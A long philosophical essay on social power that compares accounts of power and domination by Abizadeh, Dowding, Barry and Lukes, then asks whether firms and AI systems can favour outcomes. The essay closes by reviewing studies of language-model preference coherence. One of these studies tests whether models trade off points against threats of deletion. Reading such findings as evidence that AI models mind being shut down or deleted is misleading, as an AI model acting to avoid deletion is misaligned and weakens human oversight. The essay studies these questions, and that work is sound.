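Without backtracking, someone who usually loses can have more power than someone who usually wins. To simplify one of their examples, suppose that in an electorate of five, voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 join them 70 per cent of the time and otherwise side with voter 1. Voter 1 therefore loses 70 per cent of the time, but in the other 30 per cent she wins three to two, so her vote is decisive. Voter 5 is usually on the winning side, but his vote is never decisive because the other four always split three to one. D measures the difference that an agent's preference makes to the probability of an outcome, so voter 1 scores 0.3 and voter 5 scores 0.

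Ingham and Kolodny get the same ranking from Abizadeh's measure of partial contributions. It scores a vote for the winning side at 1 if it is one of three such votes, 3/4 if it is one of four and 3/5 if it is one of five. If voter 1 wants the proposal to pass, the expected score of a yes vote is 0.3 for her and 0.225 for voter 5, and the expected score of a no vote is 0.72 for her and 0.525 for him. Abizadeh could object that we should compare the votes they actually want to cast. Her yes vote then scores 0.3 and his no vote scores 0.525. But his higher score reflects how often other people agree with him, and the dispute is about whether that is power or luck.

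The committee of three illustrates another problem. Suppose Ann always voted with Bill and Carol, and then began to think for herself. If political equality means equal power in Abizadeh's sense, she has made the committee unequal by forming her own opinions, since Bill and Carol now have more power than she does. Ingham and Kolodny find it strange that the loss of equality should give her a reason not to form her own opinions.

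The black voters still have grounds for complaint, because they never get what they want and have to live under policies the majority chooses. White voters as a group also have power that black voters lack, since the result would change if all the white voters changed their votes. It is harder to say whether each white voter has a share of this power just by belonging to the group.

### The corporation that could leave

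In Abizadeh's first case about corporate taxes, a capitalist owns a giant corporation and wants to maximise its profits. If the government raised corporate taxes, he would move the corporation elsewhere, which would be catastrophic for the economy. He would not intend this harm and has not threatened anyone. The government knows how people in his position behave, so it always keeps corporate taxes low.

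The giant's luck depends on his ability to leave, though Barry's formula might suggest that he is simply lucky because he gets what he wants without trying. If the corporation could not move, the government would have no reason to fear raising its taxes. Treating whatever someone gets without trying as luck can therefore hide the power that produces it. Dowding's question about what happens when someone challenges the capitalist's interests is more useful here. The giant can respond by leaving, so he has power, even if Dowding would deny that he exercises it while taxes stay low. Abizadeh says that the giant wields elicitory power, which works without his acting. Much of this disagreement is about words, since both can say that the government has good reason to worry about the giant.

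In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Charles Lindblom argued that a whole economy can restrain a government in this way, because markets punish unwelcome reforms automatically. If a reform makes investment less profitable, businesses invest less and employ fewer people, and voters blame the government. No business owner has to intend a punishment or even think about politics. Politicians who expect unemployment will often abandon a reform before proposing it.

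The evidence suggests this pressure is real but not always decisive. Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* cites research that gives mass capital flight a central role in the French government's retreat from its 1981 programme under President François Mitterrand. Other research found that the threat of capital flight was a key factor when most OECD countries cut their tax rates between 1986 and 1990.

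Barry himself came to defend the view that capitalists have power over governments. In *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, Barry (2002) asks whether we can say this even if we never observe them doing anything. He argues that if an analysis gives voters power over politicians and consumers power over producers, it must also give owners of capital power over government. The comparison is persuasive, because manufacturers improve products for fear of losing customers who have made no threats, and politicians change policies in anticipation of elections that are still years away.

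Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, replied that there may be several equally good ways to define power, but that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and suit empirical research better. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, answered that capitalists and governments have a genuine conflict of interest, and that we can deny that capitalists collectively have power over governments only by limiting the concept of power arbitrarily. He notes that Dowding accepts that voters collectively have such power, which Barry thinks is by far the more tenuous claim. Barry seems to be right that the two claims are either both true or both false. If voters have power between elections because of what they could do at the next one, then investors also have power because of what they could do with their money.

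But his conclusion is about capitalists collectively, and a group can have power that no member has. Jaarte describes two factory owners, Alice and Andy, on opposite banks of a river. Neither factory's waste would harm the fish by itself, but together the two kinds would poison them. Each owner independently demands that Bart, a fisherman, pay for disposing of the waste. Bart has to pay one of them $1,000 a month, but neither could have forced him to pay if the other had been willing to stop. Jaarte calls Alice and Andy a diffuse collective, because they are disposed to behave in the same way but do not share goals or act as a team. He considers the investors who scare off a reforming government a diffuse collective too.

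### The owner who has to stay

In Abizadeh's second tax case, a small business owner would normally invest wherever taxes were lowest, but family responsibilities prevent him from relocating. Hundreds of mobile owners would leave if corporate taxes went up, so the government keeps taxes low. The immobile owner gets the taxes he wants, though neither his preferences nor anything he might do helps to cause them.

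Abizadeh denies that this is mere luck. Suppose the economy changes so that small businesses need highly skilled workers. Only better schools can supply them, and only higher corporate taxes can pay for the schools. The immobile owner now wants higher taxes, but so do the mobile owners, who would otherwise move somewhere with better schools. The government therefore raises taxes. The tax rate thus changes with the immobile owner's preferences, whether they are for lower or higher taxes.

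The table separates his preference from that of the mobile owners.

| | If he wants low taxes | If he wants high taxes |
|---|---|---|
| The mobile owners want low taxes | Low | Low |
| The mobile owners want high taxes | High | High |

The immobile owner gets his way in both the top left and the bottom right of the table, but comparing those entries lets their preference change with his. If we hold their preference fixed, we compare the two entries in a single row, and he makes no difference in either row. This holds even if we want a verdict that covers both economies. Ingham and Kolodny show that we can measure someone's power in each possible situation and then take the average. The immobile owner's average is zero because he has no effect in either row.

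So the answer depends on what we suppose changed his mind. If businesses have come to need skilled workers, the other owners will want higher taxes too. But he might instead want them because his daughter's classroom has a leaking roof. The mobile owners don't have that worry, so taxes would stay where they are.

Abizadeh can say that a realistic change in an owner's economic preferences is more likely to be one that affects all the owners. These preferences usually have causes, and the person in question holds a certain economic position. If we imagine that he alone changes his mind, we ignore what ties his preferences to those of other owners. When he signs a ten-year lease, he can reasonably rely on tax policy to suit businesses like his, even if he cannot foresee what those businesses will need.

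But being able to rely on an outcome does not show that it responds to you. Suppose we alter the example so that Jones gets a headache when the air pressure falls, and wants rain because he thinks it will clear his head. Falling pressure also brings rain, so his preference varies with the weather, but the rain does not explain why he wants it. The rule that an outcome must not help explain the preference therefore does not exclude Jones, though it did exclude the tenant who learned to like his rent.

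Abizadeh could add that the outcome must respond to somebody's preferences, if not the agent's own. This excludes the weather but still counts some odd cases as power. Imagine a palace gardener who had the same nurse as the king and grew up with the same temperament. Whenever the king wants war, so does the gardener, and anything that made one of them want peace would make the other want it too. Foreign policy varies with the gardener's wishes, but he has no power over it. Abizadeh might answer that a shared nurse is not a position in a social structure. That would explain why the gardener lacks structural power in Abizadeh's sense. But elicitory power is supposed to require only passing the welcome test, and it is hard to see why sharing a social class with the people who matter should amount to power if sharing a nurse with them does not.

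The argument for holding the other owners' preferences fixed does not require everyone with power to be decisive. That requirement would also exclude each mobile owner, since taxes would not change if he alone changed his mind. Suppose there are 300 mobile owners and the government will give way if at least 200 are likely to leave. Each mobile owner belongs to many groups of 200 that are just large enough to make the government give way, so he is a partial cause of low taxes, as each man at the cliff is a partial cause of the fall. The immobile owner belongs to no such group, because the government knows he will stay, and so adding him to 199 others who are ready to leave does not make 200. If the government wrongly believed that he might leave, he would count, just as a godfather's men may serve him because they wrongly believe that he can punish them.

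For the same reason, he does not belong to Jaarte's diffuse collective. Its members share a disposition to act, while he shares only their preferences. The government could exploit this by cutting taxes for companies that can move and recovering the money from those that cannot. He would object, but by Dowding's standard he would be unable to respond. On this evidence, Dowding is right to call him lucky, though his luck depends on the other owners' power.

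### Watered gardens and clean water

Abizadeh agrees that many people benefit without having power. If a neighbour happens to splash water on the plants in your parched garden, you are pleased, but this is not enough to show that you had any power over the watering. It would be different if you had some standing in the community and your neighbour watered the plants to win your favour, or if she would at least sometimes have held back if you had preferred her to.

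A benefit can also be regular without resulting from power. In Abizadeh's example, a water supply that needs no maintenance in your lifetime gives you what you want every time you turn on the tap, but it would not give you kombucha if you wanted that instead. This closely fits Dowding's description of systematic luck. Abizadeh and Dowding therefore agree that people can benefit steadily from the way society is arranged without having power, but they disagree about whether the immobile owner is one of those people.

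The water example works because it concerns one person with an unusual wish. An elected council that runs an ordinary water supply will respond to what residents want. If a newspaper reported that the chemicals in the water were dangerous, most residents would want the council to remove them, and it probably would. A resident who never votes or complains would also want them removed, and the water would have changed in line with her preferences. If we reason about her as Abizadeh reasons about the immobile owner, she has power over the water. But if she alone came to dislike the chemicals, nothing would happen. Abizadeh considers one person's change of mind in the water case and a shared change of mind in the tax case, and needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

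Dowding has a version of this problem. If we vary everyone else's preferences independently, as his definition requires, we ignore who can count on whom. On his definition, Ann has the same power whether Bill and Carol are close allies or strangers, although the difference would matter a great deal to her. He can reply that an alliance changes her prospects but not her power. That is coherent, but then anyone who judges the committee only by its members' power will miss what is wrong with it for Ann.

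The same is true of the town where the immobile owner lives. Suppose a teacher there wants higher corporate taxes when the owners do not. Later the owners come to want higher taxes for better schools, but by then she opposes them because she worries that her husband will lose his job. Both times, taxes are set as the owner wants and not as she does. Abizadeh is right that anyone assessing how fairly the town is run should consider this. But reducing the immobile owner's power would not help her, since he contributes nothing to the result. An agreement between governments not to undercut one another's taxes might, by making the mobile owners' departure less of a threat.

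## Power over others, and Lukes's appeal to interests

The teacher who never gets the tax rate she wants is complaining about what happens to her. The welcome test doesn't capture this complaint well, because it compares outcomes with the preferences of whoever may hold power. Steven Lukes considers power from the perspective of the people subject to it. He focuses mainly on domination, and he looks for it in harm to their interests.

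### Decisions, agendas and desires

Lukes's account grew out of a dispute about who ruled American cities. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, recounts that the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter argued in the 1950s that small elites were in control, and that Robert Dahl replied that neither of them had tested this. In 1958 Dahl proposed a test that required a well-defined group and a fair sample of key decisions on which the group's preferences conflicted with everyone else's. If the group's preferences regularly prevailed in these decisions, it was a ruling elite. Dahl then studied urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations in New Haven, and found that different groups won on different issues.

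Dahl's test resembles the ex post welcome test because it compares outcomes with what the supposed elite preferred. But it covers only open disputes, and winning those is just the first of Lukes's three dimensions of power.

The second is keeping issues off the agenda, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz accused Dahl of overlooking. They held that a group has power if it creates or reinforces barriers to airing a conflict in public, even if it does so unconsciously. When Dahl's followers objected, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a researcher who can find no conflict, open or covert, has to assume that everyone genuinely agrees.

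Lukes thought this conceded too much, because power can also shape what people want. In passages from 1974 that *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes, he argues that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising. Only a latent conflict then exists between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of the people they exclude, who may not know they have these interests. He adds that claims about real interests must ultimately rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute.

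A lack of open protest is poor evidence by itself for this third dimension. Lukes borrows from Charles Tilly a list of reasons why people comply with arrangements that hurt them. They may be resisting in secret, or getting enough in return to put up with them. The pursuit of esteem or identity may tie them to the system. They may not know their true interests, force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to rebel. Lukes thinks there is some truth in all these explanations. So a researcher who finds that a factory has never had a strike can't infer that the owner has shaped the workers' desires, since the workers may have decided that a strike would do them more harm than good.

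### What Lukes changed and what he kept

In 1974, Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests. By 2005 he thought this definition inadequate because it described only the exercise of power, not the capacity, and left out people who use power to benefit others, as good parents and teachers do. In the second edition, he describes power in general as a capacity to bring about significant effects, and domination as the kind of power over others that works against their interests.

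In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue on structure and agency, Hayward and Lukes discuss how far we can locate power in agents at all. Lukes continues to hold that agents can have power whose effects they do not intend, including effects that come from a failure to act. His reason is that we often hold people responsible for such effects.

Abizadeh and Lukes both accept that there can be power without intention or action, but they differ over which effects matter. Abizadeh's welcome test counts effects that the holder of power favours or could come to favour, whether they are good or bad for anyone else. For Lukes, an effect shows power if it is significant for people's interests, even if the powerful did not want it, and it shows domination if it damages the interests of those subject to the power.

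### A parent, a wife and a banker

A father makes his daughter take a medicine that she hates but needs. She takes it because he favours it, and she would go without if he preferred that, so he passes the welcome test. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, he exercises no power over her, unless we count the loss of her own choice as damage to her interests. That definition can't be right, because his authority is the same whether he uses it to give her medicine or to send her down a mine. On Lukes's later view, the father has power over his daughter but doesn't dominate her. Abizadeh agrees that power over people may be welcome or beneficial to them.

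Suppose a woman's parents taught her that wives should not work outside the home, and she is content to stay there. If she came to want a job, her husband would forbid it, and she would obey. The ex ante test shows that she lacks the power to take a job and that her husband has the power to keep her at home. Her contentment changes neither fact, just as learning to like his rent gave the tenant no power over it.

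But suppose her husband is easygoing and would agree at once if she wanted to work. By the welcome test, she has the power to take a job, even if her upbringing has made it almost impossible for her to want one. Her upbringing does not reduce this power, just as Mill's principles did not reduce his legal power over his wife. So by this test she has a freedom she will never use because of how her parents raised her, and Lukes would call attention to that upbringing.

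The welcome test can also cover the shaping of desires, if we take the daughter's desire as the outcome and her parents as the agents. If they had favoured a daughter who wanted a career, they might well have raised one. In that case, they had power over what she would come to want. To apply the test this way, though, we have to think of asking about desires in the first place.

We can't tell from this whether the parents wronged her. A teacher who gives a child a love of reading also has power over what the child wants, and most people would be grateful to her. To distinguish the teacher from the parents, we need some idea of what is good for a child.

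Lukes says that we detect hidden power by inferring that people would otherwise have thought and acted differently, in accordance with their real interests. But the child would also have thought and acted differently without the teacher, and might have cared only for football. So Lukes has to rely on real interests to distinguish domination from education. We can't discover someone's real interests by imagining her free from all influence, because nobody's desires develop that way. Critics have called the idea of real interests unempirical and paternalistic, but evidence can bear on a particular case. If women with the same upbringing generally want jobs once they have met others who work, and still want them after trying it, this supports the claim that the upbringing was bad for them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people they met are an influence too.

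The last case is a banker who approves a lending formula that turns down nearly everyone in a poor district. He has not noticed this and would not care if he did. By the ex ante test, he has power over whether the district gets loans, because he would change the formula if he came to favour lending there. But he did not favour the refusals, so on the narrower reading of favouring one's own efficacy, he did not exercise power in producing them. In this he resembles the tyrant who cares only about his adviser's directives. For Lukes, it is enough that the banker damages the residents' interests and could act otherwise. Lukes's account makes it easier to describe their situation as domination, though both accounts allow us to blame the banker.

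The accounts can also differ on who has power at all. Suppose an official could end an outbreak of lead poisoning by closing a valve, but nobody suspects that the valve is involved. She meets Lukes's usual criterion for power, because she would make a difference by acting otherwise. But she fails the welcome test, because she would not know which action to take if she wanted the outbreak to end. The welcome test is more useful to a worried parent, who should pay for an investigation before petitioning the official. Lukes could also decline to hold her responsible, but he would then have to specify what someone must be able to find out to count as powerful.

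### Clean air in Gary

Lukes's best-known example comes from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, whose book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. They had similar populations and were about equally polluted. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

Crenson's explanation was that US Steel dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Neither Gary nor its steelworks had existed before 1906, and the city owed its prosperity to the mill. For years, the company's reputation alone kept air pollution off the city's agenda. When activists did raise the issue, US Steel took no clear side. One activist recalled that its executives would agree the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought a fight would have helped. According to Crenson,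 US Steel even influenced the content of the eventual ordinance without taking any action.

A researcher who followed Dahl's method would have recorded no victories for US Steel. The company benefited because others anticipated its reactions, as the vengeful godfather does when his henchmen serve him out of fear.

Lukes concludes that US Steel exercised power over Gary's residents, who had to wait 13 years longer than neighbouring East Chicago for pollution controls. This conclusion requires evidence that the controls were in the residents' interests. People generally prefer not to breathe poison, whether or not they say so, but many of Gary's residents depended on the mill for their wages. If controls would have closed it, they might have sensibly stayed silent to keep those wages. It would help to know whether East Chicago's mills cut jobs after the city introduced controls in 1949.

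Lukes also needs evidence that the company's position caused the delay. The comparison with East Chicago supports this, but Gary also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it adopted its ordinance. Party leaders often avoid issues that might divide their supporters, so Gary's leaders could have kept air pollution off the agenda even without US Steel.

The welcome test requires other evidence. Assuming for now that a company can favour things, we would first have to establish that US Steel favoured the delay. This is likely, because controls cost money, but the executives' expressions of sympathy leave some doubt. We would then have to ask whether Gary would have adopted controls earlier if US Steel had favoured them. East Chicago is less informative about this, because it had no dominant company that could have changed its mind. Better evidence would be statements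 by Gary's officials about what they would have done if the company had asked for controls, or the outcomes of other proposals the company was known to support.

The party leaders' caution also matters less for the welcome test. Even if they would have delayed controls without considering US Steel, they might have acted at once if the company had asked. If so, US Steel had power over whether Gary had controls, although its dominance had not caused the delay.

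The example also raises a difficulty for the test. Suppose the executives sincerely wanted controls but never made the one telephone call that would have secured them, because they believed that companies should stay out of local politics. They favoured controls and did not get them, so they seem to fail the ex ante test. But it would be absurd to say that they lacked the power to get the air cleaned. The best repair is to ask what would happen if they favoured both the outcome and whatever they had to do to obtain it. They would then have made the call. Lukes avoids this difficulty because he considers what they could have done, whatever their scruples.

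Lukes and Haglund ask whether people with different moral and political views could share an analysis of who has power. In Gary, they could agree about much of what the welcome test requires. An industrialist and an environmentalist might both accept that the city would have followed US Steel's wishes, but disagree about whether 13 more years of smoke and steady wages were bad for the residents. They might also disagree about which outcomes to investigate, since someone who thought air quality was not a public concern would never have compared the two cities.

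### From power to do things to power over people

If the outcome we ask about is another person's situation, the welcome test already describes a relation between people. In his paper on the grammar of social power, Abizadeh tries to give a general form for all such relations. He analyses social power, when it works through intentional actions, as a four-place relation between an agent, an outcome, the people who assist and the people who resist. Within a given social structure, the agent has the capacity to bring about the outcome with some people's help and despite others' resistance. For example, a mayor may be able to demolish a block of flats with builders' help, despite the tenants' protests.

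Helpers may intend to act together with the agent or may only coordinate with her, strategically or otherwise. The agent may also have no helpers or face no resisters, so Abizadeh's account allows for power that overcomes no resistance, such as a popular mayor's power to open a park.

Kolodny objects that the formula makes all agential power social. A castaway who lights a fire on an empty island has no helpers and no resisters, but he still fits the formula, because it allows both groups to be empty. Abizadeh could answer that the formula applies only within a social structure, or he could require at least one of the two groups to have members. But requiring members would exclude some clear cases of social power. For example, a man who can poison a village well at night without anyone knowing has social power, even though nobody helps or resists him.

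Kolodny replaces the people who resist with people whom the outcome affects, and calls them patients. On his revised account, an agent's social power is a capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some people, thereby affecting others. The villagers are the poisoner's patients, and the castaway has none. Someone who could secretly purify the well would have social power for the same reason. Kolodny's account seems better than Abizadeh's. Resistance is still worth studying, since a mayor who can demolish the flats only if the tenants agree has less power than one who can do it against their will. But we can ask how much she can obtain, and in what circumstances, without including resistance in the definition of social power.

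We can therefore build power-over from power-to by limiting an agent's capacity to obtain outcomes to those outcomes that consist in what other people do, want or undergo. Abizadeh adds that power-over and power-with can each be the basis of the other. For example, a manager's power over her staff lets her get things done with their help, and workers who can act together in a union may gain power over their employer.

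Being able to obtain a single outcome is rarely enough to have power over someone in the ordinary sense. A diner can get a waiter to bring a glass of water, but she doesn't have much power over him. A Victorian husband had legal control over his wife's property and children, and she had no similar control over him. To describe this difference, we have to consider how many outcomes concerning one person the other can obtain, how important those outcomes are, and whether the power is mutual. The first and third are further facts about who can obtain what, but to judge which parts of someone's life are important, we have to appeal to their interests again.

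### What domination adds

Domination is commonly defined as a kind of power-over that unjustly harms those who lack it, a definition that *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* takes from the philosopher Amy Allen. The neorepublican tradition in political philosophy defines it as arbitrary power over others, whether or not anyone is harmed. If Mill never used the law against his wife, he may not have harmed her, but she still depended on his goodwill, so she may have been dominated only in the neorepublican sense.

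Neorepublicans have reason to like the ex ante test, because it reveals a kind husband's power as clearly as a cruel one's. Abizadeh suggests that anyone who wants to reduce domination should also consider structural power, including the power of people who get what they want without acting or causing anything.

The test can also help show whether power is arbitrary, because legal checks limit the outcomes an official can obtain. Suppose a judge disliked an innocent man and wanted him in prison. In a well-run legal system, an appeal court would release him, so she would not obtain the outcome she favoured, whereas an absolute monarch with the same wish would.

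But the same would be true if a criminal gang protected the man by bribing the guards. The judge would have no more power to keep him in prison, but the gang would have taken the place of the law. To explain why the appeal court is an improvement and the gang is not, we have to consider whether whoever checks the judge follows fair rules and answers to the people affected, which we can't learn by measuring how much the judge can obtain.

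Another question is whether people can suffer domination when no one dominates them. Lukes's example is housing in older American cities, where poor people and racial minorities often cannot find decent homes. He attributes power to landlords who discriminate and to officials who could improve matters but fail to, even if they don't see a problem. If the pattern comes only from the uncoordinated choices of buyers, lenders and planners, he regards it as structural rather than as power.

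Clarissa Hayward, Lukes's partner in the dialogue, thinks this leaves out much of what is wrong. Social constraints of this kind result from what people do, and people can often change them. If the constraints are significant, unequal and can be remedied, she wants to analyse them as power and domination even where no one in particular is responsible. Hayward and Lukes do agree that responsibility takes more than one form. People may share political responsibility for an outcome they all contributed to, even though none of them was at fault.

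Abizadeh would call what Hayward describes "structure power", the causal power of social structures themselves, and he sets it aside because he is concerned with the power of intentional agents. In this he is closer to Lukes, but his reasoning about the immobile business owner has a consequence that Lukes would probably reject. Suppose a homeowner wants house prices to stay high, as thousands of his neighbours do. Their votes and objections to new building keep prices up, while he never votes or objects. If a recession changed what homeowners in general wanted, his wishes would change with theirs, and housing policy might change too. Abizadeh would then have grounds to credit him with structural power over the cost of housing. Lukes would look for someone who could make a difference by acting differently, which this homeowner could not do.

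Lukes's approach is more helpful to a family looking for a flat. They would gain nothing by changing this homeowner's mind but might gain a great deal by persuading the council to allow more building. On Hayward's view, they would also have a complaint before they found anyone to address it to. That seems right, since they can show that the rules leave them without a home long before they can show who has the power to change those rules.

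## Whether firms and AI systems can favour an outcome

To ask whether US Steel had power over Gary's air, we had to assume that a company can favour things. If it can't, then it never passes the welcome test, however much it affects, and any power over the air belonged to people connected with the company. Abizadeh applies his test only to intentional agents, whose actions respond to mental states that represent the world. In his own example of a giant corporation, the preference for low taxes belongs to the capitalist who owns and controls the corporation, so the example doesn't show whether companies qualify.

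### Goals without a single owner

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea that groups can be agents in *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. A company might meet these conditions through its sales forecasts, its targets and the staff who carry out its plans.

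List's argument that such agents are real starts from how social scientists explain things. Economists treat firms as rational agents with goals, and some theories of international relations treat states the same way. List holds that if we can't explain what something does without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has the property. Physicists have grounds of this kind for believing in gravity, and we have them for thinking that firms have goals. This doesn't extend to every group. Ascribing goals to the group of pedestrians who happen to be on a street explains nothing, and when workers strike together, List regards each worker as the agent.

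The doubtful step is the claim that we need to attribute goals to the firm. An economist who assumes that a company wants profits may correctly predict that it will raise its prices, but she could have predicted this from the fact that its managers' bonuses depend on profits. In that case, "the company wants profits" may just be a convenient way of talking about the managers. List and Pettit's case is stronger for a company whose preferences differ from those of the people who run it.

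### A board that commits itself to what it rejects

Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should buy a rival if and only if the price is fair and the regulator will approve the deal.

| | Is the price fair? | Will the regulator approve? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ed | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

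If the board votes on the two premises and follows its rule, it commits itself to a purchase that two of the three directors oppose. It could instead vote directly on the purchase and reject it. But separate majorities would still hold that the price is fair and that the regulator will approve, so the board couldn't coherently explain to a shareholder why it wasn't buying.

With a third premise, such as whether the two workforces would get on, the board can commit itself to something every director opposes. If Dana rejects only the first premise, Ed only the second and Farah only the third, each premise passes by two votes to one. The company must then buy, although all three directors think it shouldn't.

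List refers to formal results that generalise this. If a group is to be rational, its view on a question must sometimes depend on what its members think about other questions too. The group may therefore hold a view that none of its members shares.

If the regulator approves the deal and the sale goes through, the sale is welcome to the company in the sense that the company had resolved to buy and would not have bought if it had resolved otherwise. The company's preference can also respond to reasons, as Abizadeh requires. In the two-premise case, if Dana read a warning from the regulator and changed her mind about approval, the board would drop the purchase. A shareholder in the rival could better predict what would happen by reading the minutes of the board's votes than by asking each director whether to buy.

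### The individualist's reply

An individualist holds that only people have preferences, so only owners and managers can hold the company's power. List describes the view that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for an intention of its managers, board members or shareholders. In the board's case it is hard to say whose intention the shorthand stands for, but the individualist can point out that each director could have stopped the purchase. Ed could have done so by voting that the price was unfair, Farah by voting that the regulator would refuse, and Dana by doing either. Even in the version with three premises, any director could have blocked the deal by changing one vote.

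They didn't, because they preferred to answer honestly and accept the result. So perhaps the purchase was welcome to them when taken together with honest voting. But Ed would rather have had an honest vote and no purchase, just as the man at gunpoint would rather have kept both his wallet and his life.

The individualist is right that the directors had power over the purchase, and we shouldn't count the company as a fourth opponent of the rival in addition to the three directors. But in the version with three premises, no director got what he or she wanted. If only individuals can wield power, and the shareholders had no opinion, then nobody wielded power in buying the rival. That seems implausible, since the purchase put the rival's staff under new management. It seems better to say that the company got the outcome it favoured through a procedure that each director had the power to obstruct.

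It doesn't follow that every company has preferences of its own. If a single owner decides everything and the company's plans change whenever he changes his mind, the shorthand is accurate and the power is his. Other critics doubt that we need group agents even when people cooperate closely. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. An individualist could use such an account to explain how the directors work together, but would still have to explain why their work led to a purchase that none of them wanted.

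Another of List's reasons for recognising group agents is that blaming individuals may not account for all the harm a company does. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, alongside anyone who knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what it did.

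This is a good argument for corporate responsibility, but the company didn't favour the sinking and so exercised no power in bringing it about. It did have the power to run its ships more safely. The disaster therefore gives us reason to treat the company as an agent only if we already think responsibility requires an agent. An individualist could support fining companies simply because fines make their owners more careful.

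### What it takes for a machine to prefer something

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with a social organisation in place of electronic hardware. Both kinds of agent take in information from different sources and need to keep their beliefs and goals reasonably consistent. But a company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may run with little human involvement. Its designers helped create it but aren't parts of it. List compares them to parents, who shape their children without being the agents of what those children do as adults.

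If agency depends on organisation and not on what something is made of, machines might have preferences too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds an interpretive view, on which anything is an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we ascribe beliefs and desires to it. For List, successful prediction is evidence that a system has goals, but the system must really have states that play the part of beliefs and desires. The difference matters for a toy robot with a hidden operator. We could predict what the robot does by supposing that it wants to reach the door, but it is the operator who wants the robot to get there.

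Some people will think that even List requires too little, because favouring an outcome takes consciousness. The word "welcome" suggests being glad of the outcome, and Abizadeh describes the states behind intentional action as "subjective". If he means that there must be something it is like to have them, then a machine without consciousness can't favour anything, and List considers conscious AI very hypothetical. But whoever excludes AI systems on this ground must also exclude companies, since hardly anyone thinks that a company feels pleased when it buys a rival. They must then accept the individualist's view of the board.

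A different requirement is judgement that responds to reasons, as all-things-considered preferences do. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, because no argument about the cost of fuel will stop it from heating an empty house. A company can meet it without being conscious. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, might meet it too. If the model is about to delete a file and a user says it is the only copy, the model may keep it. It is less clear whether the model is exercising judgement or only reproducing what people who exercise judgement tend to write.

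How much we should require of a system before we say it favours an outcome depends on why we are asking. If we want to know what would be useful to influence, it is enough that outcomes reliably follow the system's dispositions. Blame requires more, because a responsible agent must also be able to reflect on its reasons. A machine could therefore favour outcomes in a sense that matters to the people who have to deal with it, even if it would make no sense to resent it.

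### What language models choose

Even on the less demanding view, a system that chose differently each time we reworded the question wouldn't favour anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models choose consistently by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of choices among three outcomes are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

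They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that the rankings are more than a product of the multiple-choice format. But naming a painting to save requires no sacrifice when there is no fire. These are all stated preferences, which researchers contrast with revealed preferences, the ones that show in what someone actually chooses.

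Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, across 900 pairs, and then answered it. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. In another, the models chose between pieces of professional work and started on the one they picked. There, the correlation weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out models with a strong habit of picking the option in a particular position.

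Wang and colleagues prefer to keep models that choose by position in the analysis, because choosing that way is itself incoherent. This is reasonable, since a model that always takes the first option doesn't favour what the option contains. But then the professional tasks mainly show that some weak models lack preferences, and give little evidence that the others become more coherent as they improve.

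The format may also create preferences by requiring an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared these rankings with those implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When one large model had to pick a side throughout, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which removed its weakest comparisons. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many did so nearly all the time, and for many the correlation fell to around zero or below.

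A neutral answer can hide a preference, since someone who says "it depends" may have a clear view once she hears the details. But the dilemmas did supply details, so the result counts against assuming that every forced choice reveals what a model favours. Choices in dilemmas may not reveal preferences at all. Wang and colleagues object that the model in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which was told that it controlled a runaway trolley, had no reason to think the choice was real. The same seems true of most dilemmas a researcher can put in a prompt.

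Someone with a real preference should also give up more to get what matters more to them. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but could bring a penalty, such as deletion or less computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. They ran each setting 50 times and studied 48 combinations of a model and a type of consequence. Only five showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none that the researchers could detect. However, the researchers told the models that the goal was to maximise points. A model that ignored the threat of deletion may have been following that instruction, which would make the game a poor test of whether it minded being deleted.

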